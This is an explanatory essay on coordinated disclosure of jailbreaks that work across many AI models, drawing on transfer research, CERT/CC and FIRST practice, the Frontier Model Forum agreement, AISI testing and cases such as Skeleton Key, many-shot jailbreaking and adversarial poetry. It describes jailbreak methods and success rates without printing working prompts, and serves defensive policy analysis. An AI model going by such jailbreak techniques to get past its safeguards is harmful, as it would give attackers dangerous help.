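# Whom to warn before publishing a jailbreak that works on many AI models

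## Jailbreaks that work on many models, and the choice of whom to warn

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring a company uses to try to stop the model from helping with harm. One common filter is a classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks the harmful ones. Researchers usually measure a jailbreak by its attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers when someone uses the jailbreak. Some jailbreaks work on models from several companies with little or no change. Anyone who finds one and plans to publish it must decide which companies, and perhaps which governments, to warn beforehand.

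The person who finds a jailbreak is rarely the only one looking for it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking, and they mention Russian cybercriminals who have used jailbreaks in attacks.

### "Universal" and "cross-model"

A universal jailbreak works for a wide range of harmful requests, but possibly on only one model. A cross-model jailbreak works on models from several developers, but possibly for only a narrow range of requests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who work at the AI safety organisations MATS and FAR.AI, distinguish between the two. Their most recent example of a universal jailbreak got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. On that evidence alone, OpenAI is the only company to warn.

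Other writers use "universal" both for jailbreaks that work on every request and for those that work on many models. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for reporting flaws in AI systems, applies the word to flaws that affect many systems. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) switches from one meaning to the other within a single item. It reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a jailbreak that worked for every harmful cyber request tested, and concludes that such findings are "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". That may be true, but success on every request is not evidence that a jailbreak works on other companies' models. A finder who confuses the two properties can easily warn too many companies or too few.

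### Why a jailbreak for one model works on another

The idea that a single attack could break many companies' models drew wide attention in 2023. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran an automated search on small, freely available models for strings of text that made a model more likely to answer a harmful request. They then tried the strings with 388 harmful requests on commercial models whose workings they could not see. At least one string worked for 86.6% of the requests on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4, 66.0% on Google's PaLM 2 and 47.9% on Anthropic's Claude 1, but only 2.1% on Claude 2.

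These models are now old, but two details of the paper still matter. First, Zou and colleagues suggested that the attack might have succeeded so often on OpenAI's models because Vicuna, the main model in the search, had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs. Second, they told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about the attack before publishing. It also worked on Falcon and Pythia, whose makers do not appear in the paper's disclosure statement.

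Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested the guess about the cause in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They used 20 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, so nobody can recall the copies. The models came from three families (Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma) and ranged from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. The researchers combined 33 known jailbreak methods with 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 prompts. Each model answered each prompt ten times, for a total of about two million answers, and another AI model scored every answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harm). They defined a jailbreak's strength on a model as the average of its ten scores, and its success as the highest of the ten.

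To measure how similar two models were, the team gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded each model's internal representation of every prompt, which is the list of numbers the model turns the text into while processing it. For each model, they linked every prompt to the 100 others with the nearest representations. The similarity of two models is the number of links that appear in both, divided by the number that appear in either. The team used harmless prompts so that the models' refusal training would not affect the measurement.

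Angell and colleagues studied 20 models, which make 380 ordered pairs of a source model, where a jailbreak starts, and a target model. For each pair, they calculated how well a prompt's strength on the source predicted its success on the target. Their statistic is the chance that a prompt that worked on the target had scored higher on the source than a prompt that failed on the target, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Prediction was better between more similar models, and this relation was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. No pair with high similarity had poor transfer, but some dissimilar pairs had good transfer. High similarity is therefore a reason to think a second model is exposed, but low similarity doesn't rule that out.

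This correlation could have another cause, such as two companies training on the same safety data. So the team deliberately changed the similarity by distillation, training one model (the student) to imitate the answers of another (the teacher). They used three pairs, each with models from two different families, and trained each student on its teacher's answers to 52,000 instructions, all harmless. They added the student's own refusals to the training data to preserve its safeguards. Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 in the largest pair and by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the student then scored higher on the teacher than before, at every cut-off for "strong" they tried.

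This is fairly good evidence that similarity causes transfer, though imitation also changes much else about a model. Similarity jumped early in the training and then levelled off, but the gains in transfer did not follow the same curve. Angell and colleagues think this is because they measured similarity at a single layer of each model, whereas a jailbreak's success depends on the whole model. They wrote in their 2025 text that similarity "causally" improves transfer. The abstract of the conference version, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2026), uses "systematically" instead.

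Transfer also depends on the kind of jailbreak. In the conference version, jailbreaks that have the model play a persona transfer far more often than those that put a request into cipher. The proposed explanation is that attacks in natural language exploit what models have in common, while ciphers depend on the quirks of one model. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) found that attacks that tamper directly with a language model's internal representations worked on the targeted model but did not transfer to others. Outsiders cannot tamper with a commercial model's internals anyway, so the question of whom to warn will mostly arise with ordinary prompts. There is no complete theory of transfer yet. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, a 2026 follow-up to the work on added strings, identifies three statistical properties that correlate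 with transfer and notes that the field still lacked a rigorous analysis of when and why it happens.

A finder can estimate who is affected without testing every model on the market. A plain-language jailbreak that is strong on one model will probably work on its close relatives, including models that other companies have built from it or trained on its outputs, so a few tests in each family can be enough.

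The estimate is rough, however. Measuring similarity requires access to a model's internals, which outsiders have only for open-weight models. For closed models, a finder has to rely on public information about their ancestry and a few live tests. Angell and colleagues also tested models without the classifiers that companies may add, which can stop a jailbreak that would have worked on the model alone. In its first trends report, AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, though protection varied between companies, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*.

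### Coordinated disclosure, and where jailbreaks fit it badly

Software security has an established procedure, called coordinated disclosure, for flaws that outsiders find. The finder privately tells those who can fix the flaw, then publishes on an agreed date. The period of secrecy is the embargo, and the parties told before publication make up the notification list. Sometimes a third party, called a coordinator, manages the process and passes the finder's report to the affected companies. The best-known coordinator, CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has accepted reports since 1988.

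CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* distinguishes coordinated disclosure, in which the finder and the company negotiate the timetable, from "responsible" disclosure, in which the finder sets it and the company has to adapt. CERT/CC says elsewhere that coordinated disclosure aims to reduce the adversary's advantage while a repair is under way. Its guide to the process describes a finder who keeps asking "who else should I tell?" until the answer is "no one".

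Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that embargoes in this tradition lasted a few months, during which finders could share their findings privately with other affected parties. They contrast this with OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programs, which pay outsiders to report jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Those programs require a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), and the terms leave it unclear whether a finder may warn another company.

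The software procedure relies on several conditions that are missing for jailbreaks. The first is a single patch, which often doesn't exist. A programmer can usually trace a bug to particular lines of code and correct them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that models are shaped by data rather than a programmer's logic, so their flaws are harder to pin down, though they can be easy to exploit. How much this slows a repair is in dispute. Google has said that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, arguing that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both could be right, since blocking known prompts with a classifier is a smaller job than removing the weakness from the model.

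Cross-model jailbreaks also have no shared component that can be fixed once for everyone. When a code library used by a thousand products has a bug, the library's maintainers fix it once and the products update. A cross-model jailbreak exploits similarities between models that different companies trained separately, so one company's fix doesn't protect another company's users.

There is also no agreed body responsible for handling a jailbreak that works on many models. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% offered no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. According to Longpre and colleagues, companies that receive a report rarely pass it on, so the person who found the flaw has to tell each affected party separately. Researchers had asked them several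 times where to report flaws that involved more than one developer, and the answer was often a series of different forms. In September 2025, AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre set out good practice for such reports but left the handling of attacks that transfer across models as a question for further research, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

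### One model, four companies

Even a jailbreak that works on a single model can concern several companies, because a model often reaches its users through a chain of them. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a coding application, launched Composer 2, a model for writing software. Cursor built it from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. According to a Moonshot statement reproduced in Willison (2026), Cursor accessed Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI, an API provider, which is a company that sells access over the internet to its own or other developers' models. Open-weight models usually involve a fourth company, a hosting platform such as Hugging Face, which stores the files for anyone to download.

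A jailbreak found for Kimi K2.5 may or may not work on Composer 2, which Cursor built on top of that model. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports that, according to a Cursor executive, only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base and the rest was Cursor's own training. The shared base is a reason to suspect that the jailbreak carries over, and testing it on Composer 2 would settle the question.

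The opposite case is more awkward, because someone who found a jailbreak in Composer 2 at its launch would have had no reason to contact Moonshot. Cursor's announcement did not mention Kimi, and according to VentureBeat, the connection became public only when a developer intercepted the product's network traffic and found the model's identifier in it. A notification list drawn up in March could also be wrong by the end of the year. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor has since begun to train new models from scratch, so it may soon not need Moonshot's.

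Closed models also have distribution chains. Longpre and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's Claude, which people use through Anthropic's website, its API and other companies' products such as Cursor. Developers told them that a useful report has to name the model, the version and the route of access.

### Three answers

One of the three basic proposals for whom to warn is a short list of only the largest developers. In an early example, Zou and colleagues contacted four companies in 2023.

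One option is to warn everyone the jailbreak affects. Barton-Cooper and Gleave lean this way. They want an independent body to notify all affected labs and the relevant government entities at the same time, under a limited embargo. Who gets warned would then depend partly on what counts as an affected lab. Read strictly, "labs" would include Moonshot but exclude Fireworks and Hugging Face. It would include Cursor only if a company that retrains someone else's model counts as a lab.

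The remaining option is for the finder to warn no one in advance and publish to everyone at once, on the view that a period of secrecy does too little good to justify its drawbacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reject this for powerful jailbreaks, because bad actors could use one to extract dangerous information before any company had blocked it.

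## The case for warning only the largest developers

A jailbreak can unlock only what a model is able to do, so the most dangerous jailbreaks are those that work on the strongest models. Few companies make these models, which is the main argument for a short notification list. Supporters add that the same companies serve most users, so fixing their models protects most people. Their leading models are mostly closed, meaning users send requests over the internet and never hold a copy, so a company can change the safeguards for everyone within days. These companies also have security teams and known contacts, and a warning is less likely to leak from five recipients than from fifty.

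Before launching GPT-5.6 in July 2026, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of chip time searching automatically for universal jailbreaks, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). It tried the best one on CyberGym, which tests AI agents on real software vulnerabilities. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. An attacker who got past the filters would have had nearly the full skill of OpenAI's flagship model.

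With blocking on, the same attack solved 10.0% of the tasks at first, and none after OpenAI added further protections. Four outside firms had been looking for jailbreaks since June 3, and OpenAI had dealt with everything they found by the launch on July 9, so each repair took at most about five weeks. Some may have taken only days.

Large developers are also more likely to have the capacity and basic security needed to act on a warning. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI cautioned that sorting and managing such reports can take a lot of work, and that a developer needs sound basic security first, Infosecurity Magazine reported. But even large developers can be hard to reach. Barton-Cooper and Gleave often had to go through personal contacts to get a finding noticed, and found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report jailbreaks.

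### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The most formal example of a short list is an agreement among six companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They are the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit founded in 2023. All six had signed by March 2025, when the organisation announced the arrangement in Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Sharing is voluntary and covers three kinds of information:

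- flaws in models, including jailbreaks;
- threats, such as attempts to break into or manipulate a model;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons.

By then, the Forum had arranged for researchers at other member companies to be warned about several jailbreaks that Anthropic published.

Recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the permitted uses, which include repairing a company's own systems, testing its models and producing training data to close known safety gaps. The full agreement is not public, as a commenter pointed out in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders cannot check whether or how the Forum enforces these limits.

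The Forum calls the agreement's scope "deliberately narrow". It is referring mainly to the subject matter, but its reasons also favour a short list of recipients. Companies share less when they fear that doing so will help a competitor or expose them to regulators and lawsuits. Recipients who get too many irrelevant reports may miss the important ones. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, made a similar case to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in June, arguing that building on trusted relationships would be faster and more effective than setting up new institutions (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). Six companies can also manage legal uncertainty more easily than sixty, and Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies may tell each other under antitrust and export control law.

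Little is known about how much members use the channel. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and that this had supported their efforts to make their models safer. The May brief credits the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements". Neither document gives a count, or an example of a jailbreak that one company reported and another then fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have asked for figures on how much the channel is used, but none have been published, so the only evidence that it works is the Forum's own statements.

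The Forum describes sharing among members as a first step and does not defend six as the right number. In February it announced plans for a trial with other frontier companies. In May it was still working on the expansion, and as of September its *Publications* page listed no announcement that an outside company had joined. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also began using the Forum to share information about Chinese attempts to copy their models, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*.

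To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale and that its safety reviews can delay a release, according to the Forum's *Membership* page. It must also commit to funding the Forum's safety work for at least three years. For a finder, these conditions are a rough sign that a company can act on a warning, though they may also keep out rivals. Only members can use the channel directly, so an outside finder would have to tell one member and, since sharing is voluntary, hope that it informed the rest.

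### Private reports from the UK's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body with about 100 staff, looks for jailbreaks in leading models and reports them privately to the developers. "They try to fix it, report something back to us," Xander Davies, who leads the testing team, told The New York Times (*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026). The institute publishes some of its research but shares much of it only with certain government agencies and companies. According to AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the work is meant to help governments understand AI's risks and to help leading developers improve their security.

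The developers give AISI access that ordinary users never get. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI gave AISI unreleased versions of its safeguards, as well as models with no safeguards, for tests of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent in 2025. For GPT-5.6, AISI could see the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, the reasoning of the AI system that checks answers, and the classifiers' outputs in real time.

AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of the GPT-5.6 tests, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks in which the model searched for vulnerabilities and developed exploits for them. After each report, OpenAI tried to reproduce the jailbreak and block it. By launch it had worked through the jailbreaks AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones. AISI also found a universal jailbreak for the previous model, GPT-5.5, in six hours, and OpenAI updated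 its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

Some reports have led to more thorough repairs. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how British and American government testers found a universal jailbreak that hid harmful exchanges from the company's classifiers. Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the underlying weakness instead of blocking only that method. At critical times the company and the testers were in touch every day, which neither side could sustain with dozens of partners.

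There is also some evidence that large companies' spending on safeguards makes their models harder to jailbreak. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) compared two models released six months apart. The first took about ten minutes to break, using an attack that was already public, while the second took more than seven hours. Davies attributed such gains mainly to companies' investment in safeguards such as classifiers and extra training, and much less to the models becoming more capable. A company that has already built these safeguards can update them when it receives a warning.

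AISI's work is good evidence that a private report to a large developer can lead to a fix. It is weaker evidence about whom to warn of a jailbreak that works on many models, because most of these reports concerned one company's defences. Anthropic notes that testers tailored some of their methods to its safeguards.

### Two warnings from 2024

Before the Forum's agreement, companies that found jailbreaks in each other's models chose whom to warn case by case. In April 2024 Anthropic published a technique that exploited the long inputs newer models had begun to accept, and that worked on its own models and those of other companies. *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) says that Anthropic had "briefed other AI developers" in advance and had confidentially told "many of our fellow researchers both in academia and at competing AI companies". It does not name them. Academics cannot repair a commercial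 model, but Anthropic hoped that wider awareness would speed up the search for a fix.

Two of Anthropic's findings support warning large developers first. The technique often needed a shorter prompt on larger models, which are potentially the most harmful. The best defence, checking and altering prompts before they reach the model, also suits closed models. It cut the attack success rate from 61% to 2% in one case, whereas training the model to refuse only delayed the jailbreak. A company can put such a check in front of a model on its own servers, but someone running a downloaded copy can leave it out.

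Microsoft's warning about a jailbreak called Skeleton Key, also in 2024, went to a broader group. In tests that April and May, the jailbreak worked on seven models from six companies: Meta, Google, OpenAI, Mistral, Anthropic and Cohere. *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique* says Microsoft shared the research with "the affected AI vendors before publication". Mistral, from France, and Cohere, from Canada, are much smaller than the other four. Microsoft chose the recipients by test results, so it could identify only affected companies whose models it had tested. For another jailbreak, Crescendo, Microsoft quickly told other vendors so that they could check for themselves whether they were affected.

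Neither case is a strong precedent for warning only the largest developers. Anthropic's list included people outside industry, and Microsoft's approach is closer to warning every affected company.

### How long the strongest models stay ahead

The argument from capability depends on a gap between the companies on the list and everyone else. In December 2026 the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, trail the best closed ones by some months, so they can do roughly what the leaders could do earlier in the year, and that was already worrying. By May, according to the New York Times article, AISI had found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network in much less than the 20 hours a skilled human would usually need. If that ability justified a warning in May, it will justify one when a cheaper model has it, even if the leading models can do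 more by then.

Meserole told Congress that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, can transfer the stronger model's capabilities without its safeguards. The experiments described earlier suggest that it also makes jailbreaks more likely to transfer between the two models. Some of the models just behind the leaders may therefore be both dangerous when jailbroken and especially likely to share the leaders' weaknesses.

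Supporters of a short list have a good argument about open-weight models. Anyone who downloads one can alter it directly to remove its safeguards, as Davies points out, and there has been much less progress in protecting these models. An attacker who can remove the safeguards doesn't need a jailbreak, so warning the developer prevents little harm from downloaded copies.

That answer doesn't cover companies outside the Forum that run capable models on their own servers. One is SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to the company, with evidence that its model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. If capability is the only criterion, it is hard to see why a finder should warn all six Forum members but not SpaceXAI.

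### Attackers who can choose another model

A company's number of users is a good guide to where most people will come across a jailbreak. It probably also helps predict where opportunists will try it, since they may use the chatbot they already have and give up if the jailbreak fails. But a determined attacker can use any model, and some are far easier to break than others. In Davies's tests, the latest models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to about five hours to break. Attackers already look beyond the Forum's members. Meserole cites a report that they have used models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in cyberattacks.

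A jailbreak that works on many models makes it especially easy for an attacker to switch between them. If the largest companies have blocked it by the time the finder publishes, an attacker can use the same prompt on the model of a company that wasn't warned. Millions of users may be safer on the repaired models, but the fixes delay the few people most intent on causing harm by little more than the time it takes to open another account.

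The reply is that attackers pushed to a weaker model also lose capability. According to Meserole, hackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have used advanced AI agents in their operations, which suggests that they will go to some trouble to use strong models. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, give a rough idea of the loss. Meserole puts the leading scores at roughly 60% at the start of 2025 and around 80% a year later, so an attacker limited to models a year behind would have given up about 20 percentage points. The loss would be smaller with a lag of a few months, and fixing software is only a loose proxy for attacking it.

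How much this loss matters depends on the target. In OpenAI's tests, even GPT-5.6 Sol could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended system by itself, so pushing attackers to a weaker model gives such systems a further margin of safety. Meserole expects AI to have an especially large effect on small operators with weak defences, in sectors such as water, healthcare and local government. A model some months behind the best may be capable enough to attack one of them.

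## The case for warning every affected developer

If researchers warn only a few developers before publishing a jailbreak, the rest learn of it on the same day as attackers, and their customers bear a risk that somebody else chose for them. People who favour warning more developers think this is unfair. They also think it is poor security, since a company can't block a jailbreak it hasn't heard of. People who coordinate software repairs had already concluded that every company whose product has a flaw should hear of it, as close to the same time as possible.

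Householder, Wassermann and colleagues (2017) wrote *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, which CERT/CC keeps updated online. In the chapter *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, CERT/CC writes that warning some affected companies in advance while others hear only on publication raises questions of fairness. It wants every affected vendor, meaning whoever makes or maintains a product with the flaw, to learn as much as possible as early as possible. In the process CERT/CC outlines in *Response Pacing and Synchronization*, the companies learn of the flaw at the same time, prepare their fixes in parallel and wait for one another before anyone publishes.

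If companies hold their fixes until the slowest is ready, the customers of the fastest stay exposed in the meantime. But *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020), from the international Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), warns that a company that releases its fix early can reveal to attackers that other products have the same flaw. This conflict is milder for AI models that companies run on their own servers. These companies can switch on a new filter without publishing a patch for attackers to study, so only the finder's publication has to wait for the slowest developer.

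One of FIRST's two examples of flaws that companies handled separately is httpoxy, a web server flaw discovered in 2001. Others rediscovered it many times, but nobody investigated whether it affected similar products. After an attack exploiting it turned up in 2016, a wider search led to 14 separate entries in the standard catalogue of software flaws.

The second was in DNS, the internet's address system. One DNS program had a defence by 1999, but many others lacked it until 2008, when somebody demonstrated a practical attack. People had already stressed the importance of that defence on public mailing lists, so the case is better evidence for contacting each company directly than for keeping a flaw secret.

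### Working out who shares the flaw

CERT/CC distinguishes two kinds of supply chain in *Multiparty CVD*. In a vertical supply chain, many products contain the same faulty component, and one company writes a fix that the others install. In a horizontal one, several companies have the same flaw in separate products, and each must write its own fix. A cross-model jailbreak is a horizontal case, but each developer may also have its own vertical chain, in which it supplies API providers and application makers.

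CERT/CC considers horizontal cases rare in software and very hard to coordinate. One from 2002, in a protocol for managing network equipment, is still among the most complex it has handled. Such cases are probably much more common with jailbreaks, because plain-language prompts transfer so well between models.

FIRST sorts the other companies a finder should consider into three groups. Upstream vendors supply the technology behind a product, and downstream vendors build on the product. Peer vendors either make something comparable independently or build on the same supplier's technology. For a jailbreak in Cursor's Composer 2, which was built from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, Moonshot would be upstream. Peers would include any other company that had built a coding model from Kimi K2.5 and any developer that had trained a coding model from scratch.

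FIRST leaves most of the work of tracing these links to the companies. It says they should consider tracking the outside components they use, know their peers, and set up channels with suppliers and customers in advance. Because a finder can't see everyone who uses a component, FIRST suggests reporting to a coordinator, or having the first company that receives the report pass it to one. In *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, CERT/CC likewise invites finders to contact it if they are unsure who is affected or have had no reply.

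Someone with a jailbreak has one advantage over someone with a software bug, which is that they can try the same prompt on any model with a public interface without knowing what is inside it. The resulting list of affected developers will still have gaps. CERT/CC warns coordinators that they are "almost guaranteed" either to miss a downstream company or to keep fast companies waiting for slow ones.

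CERT/CC's *Finding Vendor Contacts* lists many ways to reach a company that has no obvious contact, from checking its website for a security page to sending a fax. CERT/CC doesn't expect anyone to try them all. After a reasonable effort, a finder may publish or ask a coordinator to keep trying.

### Advice for researchers who attack language models

Academic researchers have been slow to take up these habits. In *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) reviewed 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology, published from 2019 to 2024. None reported a coordinated disclosure. That is partly because many tested attacks on ageing models or ones the researchers had trained themselves, but papers on newer commercial models didn't report one either. The sample excluded work that hadn't been peer reviewed, such as the 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues,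 who did warn four companies.

Lent and colleagues advise researchers to contact the relevant parties 60 to 90 days before publication and to say in the paper that they did so. For open-weight models, they recommend "best-effort attempts" to alert the developer or the platform that hosts the files. If the developer is small, a researcher can open an issue on GitHub or Hugging Face, or email the people who wrote the paper introducing the model. Issues on those sites are usually public, so CERT/CC advises posting only a request for a private contact and leaving out the details.

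Developers who are warned may not fix the flaw, because retraining a model can be too expensive. Lent and colleagues think disclosure is still worthwhile, since it lets the people affected make an informed decision about the risk.

They also worry that disclosure won't scale, because the field encourages researchers to test more and more models and nobody can automate the personal contact that disclosure depends on. But the work of disclosure grows with the number of companies, which rises more slowly than the number of models. The 20 models in Angell and colleagues' study of transfer came from only three developers.

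The recommended notice of 60 days is longer than the 45 days CERT/CC waits by default before publishing, and CERT/CC suggests considering a shorter embargo when many companies are involved. OpenAI's repairs before the launch of GPT-5.6 took about five weeks at most, so a large developer may not need 60 days, but a small one that has never handled such a report might use all of them.

### CERT/CC's list of April 2025

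The best-documented attempt to warn developers about cross-model jailbreaks is CERT/CC's case from spring 2025. Two people had each reported a plain-language jailbreak that worked almost word for word on several companies' services. CERT/CC published both on 25 April as note VU#667211, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). It considered them low-severity on their own but thought their effect on so many systems raised the risk.

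The first jailbreak affected eight services, and the second affected all but Meta AI. The note gives the date CERT/CC notified each company, so anyone can work out how much warning each had.

| Company | Service | Notified (2025) | Days before publication | Company statement in the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | 6 March | 50 | None |
| Anthropic | Claude | 6 March | 50 | None |
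| Google | Gemini | 6 March | 50 | None |
| Mistral AI | Mistral | 6 March | 50 | None |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Dated 27 March |
| Meta | Meta AI | 18 March | 38 | None |
| X | Grok | 8 April | 17 | None |
| Microsoft | Copilot | No entry | Unknown | No entry |

CERT/CC notified the companies at different times, and the note gives no reason. CERT/CC may have learned later that Meta's and X's services were affected, or it may have had trouble finding the right contact. The last entry is for X, the social network, although xAI developed Grok. CERT/CC published 17 days after notifying X, without giving X as much time as the others. No company got the 60 days that Lent and colleagues recommend.

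The note lists Copilot as affected by both jailbreaks but has no entry for Microsoft, so it doesn't show whether anyone told the company. Microsoft could have heard another way, for instance from OpenAI, which supplied models for Copilot.

The CERT/CC note also lists no hosting platforms or separate API providers, although DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral all release open-weight models that other companies run. The note lists services rather than models, and a jailbreak that works in the Meta AI app may fail on a copy of Llama hosted elsewhere. Still, the companies running these models had reason to check. The note also omits developers such as Alibaba and Cohere. It doesn't specify which services anyone tested, so the jailbreaks may have failed on those developers' models, or nobody may have tried them.

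CERT/CC copies companies' statements word for word into its notes and accepts them even after publication. This note contains only DeepSeek's statement. DeepSeek called the finding a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in the system's architecture, and promised to keep improving its protections. The record marks DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by the first jailbreak, although CERT/CC's overview lists it among the affected services. The label seems to reflect a disagreement about what counts as a vulnerability.

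The other six companies are listed as "Unknown", with no statement. Yet according to CERT/CC's summary, "various affected vendors" had provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak. Some companies may have replied privately, but the public record doesn't identify them.

CERT/CC also publishes a machine-readable version of the note, which can mark a company only as known to be affected or known not to be, so its status fields leave out the six companies listed as unknown. A program that checked only those fields would find a single company, DeepSeek, marked as unaffected.

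The case is mixed evidence for warning the longer list of developers. CERT/CC notified seven competitors in three countries, and it told DeepSeek on the same day as OpenAI even though China has its own rules on reporting software flaws to the state. But the note doesn't list which companies changed their services, or when, so outsiders can't tell whether 50 days' notice protected users better than 17.

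### Nine companies and one reply

Some finders notify developers themselves. Late in 2025 Icaro Lab, a joint project of Sapienza University of Rome and the AI safety company DEXAI, published *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, as MLex reported. The researchers found that harmful requests written as poems could get past models' safeguards. They tried 20 prompts in Italian and English on 25 models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Alibaba (the maker of Qwen), Mistral, Meta, xAI and Moonshot, according to *Study reveals poetic prompting can sometimes jailbreak AI models* (2025). The list of developers to notify is long because the method worked on models from many of them.

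Euronews (2025) reported that the team contacted all the companies involved before publishing and gave them the full dataset. Only Anthropic had responded, saying it was reviewing the study. eWeek's *AI’s Safety Barriers Undermined by Poetic Jailbreaks* attributes the same account to Bisconti, one of the researchers.

This list was a little longer than CERT/CC's and included three Chinese developers instead of one. The researchers warned the companies whose models they had tested, a simple rule much like Microsoft's for Skeleton Key. Such a list is easy to justify and another team could reproduce it, but like Microsoft's, it leaves out developers whose models weren't tested. Cohere, which was affected in Microsoft's tests, would not have been on it.

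One of nine companies answered the Italian team, and one of seven has a public statement in CERT/CC's note. A company can block a jailbreak without writing back, so the finder can't tell whether a silent company is working on a fix or overlooked the email. Coordinated disclosure also depends on agreeing on a publication date, which a finder can't do with companies that don't reply.

### When a coordinator draws up the list

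A coordinator starts with better contacts than the finder. According to CERT/CC's *Contact Management*, most finders need only bookmark a company's security page, whereas a coordinator has to maintain contacts across the industry. FIRST describes coordinators consulting a vendor directory to work out who is affected, looking for peers that the finder missed, and passing the report up and down the supply chain. Coordinators can also do their own technical analysis, which helps when a company disputes that it has a problem. The finder doesn't have to stay involved, since many companies, according to CERT/CC, are happy to receive a report even if the finder drops out immediately afterward.

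Using a coordinator can also make the list of warned developers public. The list in VU#667211 has gaps, but outsiders can see them because CERT/CC published the names and dates. The Frontier Model Forum has released nothing comparable about the jailbreaks its members share.

Coordinators may also choose to leave a company out, and CERT/CC says they sometimes have to when they cannot trust a vendor to cooperate. If a company insists on publishing sooner than the others, CERT/CC says coordinators can shorten the embargo for everyone, tell that company later so that all the companies are ready at the same time, or not tell it until publication. It calls the last option "nearly always the least optimal" choice.

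So even in software, warning everyone means warning every company that will keep to the agreement. A coordinator can enforce the agreement better than a lone finder because it will also handle later cases. A company that repeatedly releases early is likely to be left out of future warnings, which gives it a reason to wait.

The drawback is that one office has to handle all the messages. CERT/CC acknowledges that a coordinator can become a bottleneck when a case is busy. In some larger cases, it has instead put the participants in direct contact through conference calls, group meetings and private mailing lists. That speeds up communication but can make agreement harder. With AI developers, it would also put direct competitors on the same call, possibly discussing the weaknesses of each other's products.

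### Letting companies subscribe by model name

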